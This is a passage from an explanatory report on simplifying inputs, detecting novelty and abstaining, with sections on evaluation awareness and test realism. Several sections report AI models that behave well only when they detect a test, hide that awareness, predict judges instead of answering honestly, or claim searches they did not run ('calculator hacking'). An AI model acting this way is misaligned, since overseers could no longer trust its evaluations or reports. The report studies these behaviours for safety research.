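Splitting helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If each step were 95% reliable, a chain of 20 steps would be right only 36% of the time. Current models are far more accurate at each step, but a finely divided question may also need far more steps.

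Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks of isolating subquestions and the protection it gives in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models, from the Claude 1.3 generation, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In factored decomposition, the model lists subquestions, answers each in a fresh context without the original question, and then uses the answers to choose an option. The researchers compared this method with answering directly after worked examples, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and answering the subquestions together in one context.

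To test for bias, the researchers added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. They also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed, which should happen often if the model relies on that reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Points lost to a suggested wrong answer | Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.7% | 16.6 | – |
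| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions, isolated | 81.8% | 9.2 | 33.6% |

The last two rows differ mainly in isolation, which lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on neutral questions but raised it by about 16 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. By the earlier rule, L / (L + G), isolation raises overall accuracy if more than about 19% of questions contain such a suggestion. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the threshold is about 35%.

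Some of the lost accuracy came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question, which is a small version of the translation problem. The protection was incomplete, probably because the model still read the full question, including the user's remark, when it wrote the subquestions and when it chose the final answer. A low-bandwidth system would hide the full question then too, which would presumably increase both the protection and the loss of accuracy. None of these experiments used such a system on realistic questions, so they are better evidence for splitting questions in general than for splitting them into pieces of a few words each.

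### Hiding information about people from the AI

Limiting what the AI itself learns is meant to prevent a different failure, in which the AI reports what its judges would believe instead of what it knows. Suppose developers train the coffee robot to answer questions and reward answers that human judges believe are right. The robot's arm breaks a vase just outside the camera's view, and a judge who has watched the video asks whether anything broke. An honest model answers yes, but a model that has learned to predict what the judge would say answers no and gets the reward. Christiano calls the second strategy the instrumental policy and worries that it may be easier to learn than honesty.

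In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he considers making that strategy harder to learn. If the training data revealed little about people or the training process, the model couldn't easily predict its judges and might fall back on answering honestly. He gives three reasons for doubting this:

- Information leaks. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and a model could reuse that knowledge to predict their answers.
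- The training answers are themselves evidence. In the vase example, a few dozen judgements would show that judges answer "no" whenever the damage is out of view.
- The protection depends on keeping fixed facts secret from a system that keeps getting better at inference. Christiano compares this to "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works.

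He prefers methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. Hiding information defeats the particular arguments that led him to expect the instrumental policy, so he would reconsider it, but only if other approaches failed.

Instead of filtering a model's data, developers could censor its internal representations. A commenter on Christiano's post explains why this is hard when the secret is what humans are like. The method trains an adversary to extract the secret, and developers can only measure its success if it doesn't already know the answer. They can't repeat the training in many worlds with different kinds of people, and an adversary trained on questions about people would learn the facts itself.

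### Removing dates and news

A model might also behave well only when its input suggests that it is in training or being tested. A model's training data end at some date, so news of a later event is strong evidence that training is over. A model that behaved badly only when its input included such news would look safe throughout training.

Developers could respond by deleting dates and recent events from every input, but the filter would have to be almost perfect, because a new software version, an unfamiliar price or the name of a new official also reveals roughly how much time has passed. The model also often needs the date for its task, for example to tell whether a passport has expired or which tax rate applies.

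Even a perfect filter would leave other signs of a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examined whether models believed a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) saying that they were talking to real users. The prompt did not effectively convince them. They judged that they were under evaluation at least about as often without a system prompt as with this one. The result held across model families and sizes, and the paper attributes it to the wording of the test prompts, which outweighed the explicit statement.

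### Making tests look like real use

Evaluators can build tests from real use instead of deleting cues one by one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does this for coding agents by reconstructing tasks from logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code. With real tasks, the evaluators can separate cues in the task from cues in the surrounding software environment.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a large scale at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then searched the replies for misbehaviour.

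They ran three checks on GPT-5.2 to see whether this removed the signs of a test. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its overseers would check its work. In the table, the first row covers all the traditional tests and the other two cover tests of alignment. The last column is an upper limit, calculated from the finding that every simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

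| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | at most 14% |
| States that it is under evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | at most 0.05% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% | at most 0.31% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so deleting dates would have made little difference. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

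The first row shows how much a test can miss. Suppose a model misbehaved whenever a judge like this one took the conversation to be real. It would misbehave in 95% of real conversations but only about 1% of the traditional tests. In simulated deployment it would misbehave at least 86% of the time, giving graders many chances to catch it. The judge's results imply that the total variation distance between the traditional tests and real use is at least 0.93. The similar rates in simulated deployment and real use don't prove that the distance between those two is small, because a better judge might find differences that this one missed.

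Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When a judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the imitator also had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

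The simulations also predicted behaviour after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's other test, built from deliberately difficult prompts, covered only forbidden content such as sexual material. For those categories, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

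### Models that don't mention the test

Two of the three checks depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar check on a language model called Beam and cautions that not mentioning the test is not evidence that a model is unaware of it. The scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) accounts for this by counting a mention of a test even if it appears in only one version of a conversation, because the model may have had the same suspicion in the other version without writing it down.

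*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that can tell when it is being tested but was trained, for research, not to mention this in its reasoning. It recognizes tests from ordinary cues in the prompt almost as well as the model it was built from. When it does, it leaves a marker in its answer, so researchers can check a proposed detector against known cases. The paper also describes an earlier model that added optional labels called type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. Adjusting that model's internal activations towards "deployment" reduced the habit, which suggests a way to weaken a cue's effect without deleting it from the input.

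Such adjustments may not work for every model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that detecting a test, acting on the detection and having an internal representation that researchers can adjust are partly independent. It also cites a study in which models tested for scheming took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. A model may therefore do well on a recognisable test partly because it recognises the test.

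Replaying real conversations avoids many of these cues, but it covers only situations that have already occurred. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Replayed conversations are also older than those the new model will have, so a model that misbehaved only after learning of a more recent event would pass the test. Running the same graders on real conversations after release, as Williams and colleagues do, could reveal the problem, but by then people would already be using the model.

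## Checking what was lost, and choosing between simplifying and abstaining

A system can do well on ordinary tests even when an edit to its input removes something it needs, because the missing part rarely matters in those tests. For example, a coffee robot with a filter that paints out new objects would pass every test on a bare counter, so engineers also need tests in which the removed part matters. They also need a fallback for inputs that no edit makes safe.

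### A test in five steps

1. Measure accuracy on familiar data with and without the edit. If the edit lowers accuracy, it has either removed useful evidence or made the inputs look unfamiliar, as blank patches can. If retraining on edited data restores the accuracy, unfamiliarity was the cause.
2. Measure accuracy on inputs whose novelty is irrelevant, such as a counter with a new tablecloth. If the edit doesn't raise accuracy here, it has no benefit to set against its risks.
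3. Measure accuracy on inputs built so that the novelty changes the right answer, such as a counter with a vase in the arm's path. In a failure, the arm moves as smoothly as it would over a bare counter.
4. Train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the domain from the edited inputs or the model's features. If a probe can still identify the hospital from an edited slide, the model can still use the hospital as a shortcut. If a probe can't tell counters with a vase from bare ones, an alarm that relies on the same data probably can't either.
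5. Report the results for rare groups separately. In a failure, the average barely changes while one group's accuracy collapses.

For step 3, engineers can photograph the same vase twice, once in the arm's path and once off to the side. If the robot steers around the vase on raw images but makes the same movement in both scenes on edited ones, the edit has removed the vase's position. Engineers need to test the raw images first, because the model may never have used the vase's position. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, describes models that carried out their usual grasp even after the target object was gone.

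For step 4, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a linear probe on a classifier's features to separate familiar images from novel ones. Real detectors don't have examples of the novel images in advance, so the probe's error estimates the minimum for any detector that uses those features. Even this probe couldn't clearly separate the harder sets of novel images from familiar ones.

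Step 5 needs enough cases from each group. If a group makes up 2% of the inputs and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the overall average falls by only one point. With 20 cases from that group, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points.

### Measuring whether a robot used new information

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes an experiment that engineers can adapt for step 3. Partway through a simulated task, something changes, such as an obstacle appearing on the arm's route. In the live condition, the controller keeps receiving new images. In the frozen condition, it receives the last image from before the change for a while, equal to one-eighth of the length of a normal run. The benefit of new images is

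G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen),

where S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ the success rate without it. The second bracket is there because freezing the image also does harm in undisturbed runs.

| Controller | Obstacle, live | Obstacle, frozen | Dropped object, live | Dropped object, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8% | 13.8% | 18.3% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 21.1% | 41.3% | 65.3% | 19.4% |
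| Anchor-Align | 13.9% | 25.6% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| FastWAM | 18.3% | 36.3% | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 9.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 3.8% |

When the robot dropped the object it was carrying, all five controllers did better with live images than with frozen ones. For π0.5, G was (65.3 − 19.4) − (93.3 − 88.1) = 40.7 points. When an obstacle appeared, four of the five did better with frozen images, and Cosmos Policy's G was about −56 points. These four probably reacted to the obstacle but could not steer around it.

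This doesn't show that hiding obstacles is safe. The controllers received live images again once the freeze ended. Success also meant completing the task, so a run in which the arm knocked the obstacle aside might have counted as a success. A test of the coffee robot would have to count broken vases as failures.

A negative G also doesn't prove that a controller ignored the new images. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and none with frozen ones. Its G was still −46.1 points, because freezing the image in undisturbed runs lowered its success rate by 51.5 points. Engineers should therefore report the two differences alongside G.

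To test an edit, engineers can replace "live" with "raw" and "frozen" with "edited". A positive G then means the edit does more harm when something relevant changes than when nothing does.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also gives a reason to test changes in combination. Changing an object's colour barely affected π0.5, which succeeded in 92.5% of runs, and changing the container's shape and position reduced its success rate to 70.0%. With both changes, it succeeded in only 12.5%. All five controllers scored between 9% and 13% on this pair, roughly equivalent to completing one of the eight tasks tested, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impractical.

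### Why simplification can silence the alarm

Many systems have an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. If the detector receives the edited input, the edit limits how well it can work. Let h be the share of novel inputs that set off the alarm and f the share of familiar inputs that do. Because "the alarm goes off" is an event, the total variation distance limits the difference between these shares:

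h − f ≤ TV(P_g, Q_g),

where P_g and Q_g are the distributions of familiar and novel inputs after the edit. If the edit reduces the distance to 0.1, an alarm that goes off for 5% of familiar inputs can catch at most 15% of novel ones. If the edit makes the two distributions identical, the alarm is no better than chance. The reduction in distance that helps the controller is therefore also what disables the alarm.

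Training can have the same effect inside a network, even when nobody edits the input. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves this for an ideal information bottleneck trained on a single domain. The proof divides the input into class features, which determine the label, and independent domain features, which show what kind of image it is. Suppose a network learns to distinguish types of tissue in microscope slides. Every training image is a slide, so recognising slides doesn't help to predict the label, and the best encoding Z drops that information:

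I(X_d;Z) = 0,

where X_d stands for the domain features. If this network later receives a photograph of a street, its encoding contains no sign that the photograph isn't a slide.

Real networks rarely compress their inputs this fully, so the researchers tested how much the problem matters in practice on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, diseased leaves and yoga poses. They trained classifiers on two-thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested detectors on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The table gives the share of familiar images that each detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the novel ones. The figures are for ResNet-50, averaged over ten of the datasets.

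| What the detector uses | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance in the classifier's features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Distance in a general-purpose network's features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| General-purpose network, then the classifier's features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

A detector based on a colon tissue classifier's highest probability wrongly flagged 38.2% of tissue slides when set to catch 95% of handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like tissue. The classifier, a ResNet-50, had been trained on varied photographs before the researchers trained it on each dataset, so broad pretraining didn't prevent the problem.

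The remedy, in the last row, has two stages. First, DINOv2, a network trained on a wide range of images and used here without further training, measures how far each input is from its nearest training images. An input passes if this distance is below a threshold, set so that 99% of the training images pass. A second detector then uses the classifier's own features to look for new classes among the images that pass.

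The filter fails when the training data contain outliers. In a dataset of rocks, images such as a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that the false-alarm rate for other domains was 52.5%. Setting the threshold to accept only 98% of training images reduced the rate to 27.9%. The experiments also don't measure I(X_d;Z) directly, so poor detection may mean that the information is missing or that the detector uses it badly.

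Li and colleagues found a similar failure within one domain. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The detector ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

They also object to using the model's uncertainty to detect inputs outside its training distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar animal, and it can confidently misclassify a dog that shares some features with cats.

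The practical rule is to detect novelty from the input before any edit, using features that weren't trained only for the task. This doesn't require comparing individual pixels. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that features can give fewer false alarms than raw data because they leave out variation unrelated to novelty. They use an information bottleneck whose label is "familiar or novel" instead of the task's label, which rewards keeping signs of novelty. Their method was among the top three of 21 on every dataset and network they tested. However, it builds on the features of an already trained network, so it can't recover anything that network has discarded, and it requires assumptions about what novel data look like.

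### Asking for help or stopping

Plaut argues that a system should detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously. In cases like the vase, the system needs outside guidance, but people can't watch every system all the time and may react too slowly. Plaut therefore proposes that the system itself request supervision and act safely until help arrives, for example by doing nothing.

A misaligned system might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut replies that the method is meant as part of alignment training, not as a way to catch misbehaviour after deployment. A system trained to be uncertain about its true objective would have a reason to ask for supervision.

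The hardest test of this proposal so far uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the game to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In training, the coin is always at the far right, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent jumps over it and runs skilfully to the right-hand wall.

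In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let this agent get its next move from a second agent, which was trained with the coin in random places. This help always improved the results. But when uncertainty about the agent's own next move triggered the help, it mostly came after the agent had reached the wall and already missed the coin. Getting help at random times worked better, and about as well as using a standard anomaly detector to decide when to get help.

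To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for asking for help on the changed game itself, which wouldn't be possible in a real deployment. The policy given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given the agent's internal features asked for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all.

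The raw image is necessary here but not enough. An anomaly detector that used raw images but was not trained on the changed game did only slightly better than the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels.

In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut describes, the helper takes over for the rest of the level. Sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble of networks, again did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple ones in which the agent asks for help either when its highest action probability is low or with a fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent that has gone wrong spends longer in the level, which gives it more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless, since asking late would be useless if touching the wall killed the player.

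Stopping has worked better for language models that use tools. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, safety rose by 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from quitting, because the experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning the option to quit.

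In another study, of 15 language models, Plaut found that chat models' answers to multiple-choice questions are more often right when the model gives them higher probabilities, and that this relationship is stronger in more capable models. The probability isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right, so an engineer who uses it to decide when the model should abstain has to set the threshold from labelled examples.

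Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks whenever its situation is far from anything it has experienced. The proof assumes that the agent can measure this distance perfectly and that what it has learned carries over to similar situations. An edit that makes the counter with the vase identical to the bare counter would reduce the measured distance to zero, so the agent would not ask for help.

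In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing the robot after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five controllers and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. The improvement may be misleading, because the disturbance may have been largely over by the time the robot resumed. After pausing, π0.5 succeeded in 89% to 98% of runs whatever the disturbance, much as it did in undisturbed runs. Pausing would not remove a lasting obstacle, such as a vase in front of the robot.

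### Comparing the costs

Suppose that missing a relevant novelty costs 100, as when the arm breaks a vase, and that handing an input to a person costs 1. Let q be the share of novel inputs whose novelty matters. Simplifying then costs an average of 100q per novel input, even if it handles all the others perfectly, while handing over costs 1. Simplifying is cheaper only if

100q < 1, or q < 1%.

With 1,000 novel inputs of which 50 matter, simplifying costs 5,000 and handing over costs 1,000. If only two matter, simplifying costs 200.

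Simplifying usually causes some errors on harmless novelties too. If it fails on 5% of them at a cost of 10 each, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A handover costs more if it holds up urgent work, which raises the threshold. If each handover costs 20 and simplifying causes no errors on harmless novelties, the threshold rises to q = 20%.

Showing that q is below 1% takes a fair amount of data. If a person reviews 300 randomly chosen novel inputs in their raw form and finds that none of the novelties matter, the engineer can be about 95% confident that q is below 1%. If even one of them matters, the engineer can no longer be that confident.

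This comparison assumes that the system already knows which inputs are novel. Suppose instead that it relies on an alarm, handing over every input that sets it off and simplifying the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 10 of those matter, so q is 10%. The table uses two of the false-alarm rates that *Domain Feature Collapse* reports for other domains, with each alarm set to catch 95% of novel inputs.

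| Policy | Cost of handovers | Expected cost of missed novelties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hand over everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Alarm with 2.5% false alarms | 343 | 50 | 393 |
| Alarm with 38.9% false alarms | 3,946 | 50 | 3,996 |

Using the better alarm gives a total less than half that of simplifying everything, while using the worse one gives a total four times as high. A vase in a kitchen is more like a new class in a familiar domain, for which even the two-stage detector had a false-alarm rate of 64.3%. At that rate, the total would be about 6,500. A less sensitive setting would reduce handovers but miss more vases.

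A further check can reduce the number of handovers. When the alarm goes off, a more broadly trained model could judge from the raw image whether the new object affects the task, and the system would simplify the image only if the object seemed harmless. Suppose q is 10% among the flagged novel inputs and the check clears 80% of the harmless novelties. The check then saves money if it wrongly clears fewer than about 7% of the relevant ones.

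### Adapting the model instead

Adapting the model requires data and training up front, but handling each novel input may then take less work. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks left out of this training, success with obstacles in the arm's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%.

Suppose the adapted coffee robot fails in 3.7% of the cases where the novelty matters and handles the rest perfectly. With q at 10%, the robot's errors cost an average of 0.37 per novel input, compared with 1 for handing over and 10 for simplifying. If the adaptation itself cost 2,000, adapting would become cheaper overall than handing over after about 3,200 novel inputs. But if every novelty mattered, the robot's errors would cost an average of 3.7 per novel input, and handing over would remain cheaper.

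The result with obstacles is a favourable case. After the same training, success with shifted cameras rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The training also included every kind of disturbance in the test, so the results don't show how well the robot would handle an unforeseen kind.

The same applies to CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level later. This fix is easy to make, but the designer has to realise beforehand that the coin's position might change.

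Handing control to a person can also help the model adapt. When the person steers the arm around a vase, the system can record the raw images and the correct movements for later training. Simplifying the image produces no such example, and if the system stores only the edited images, its records won't show the vase.
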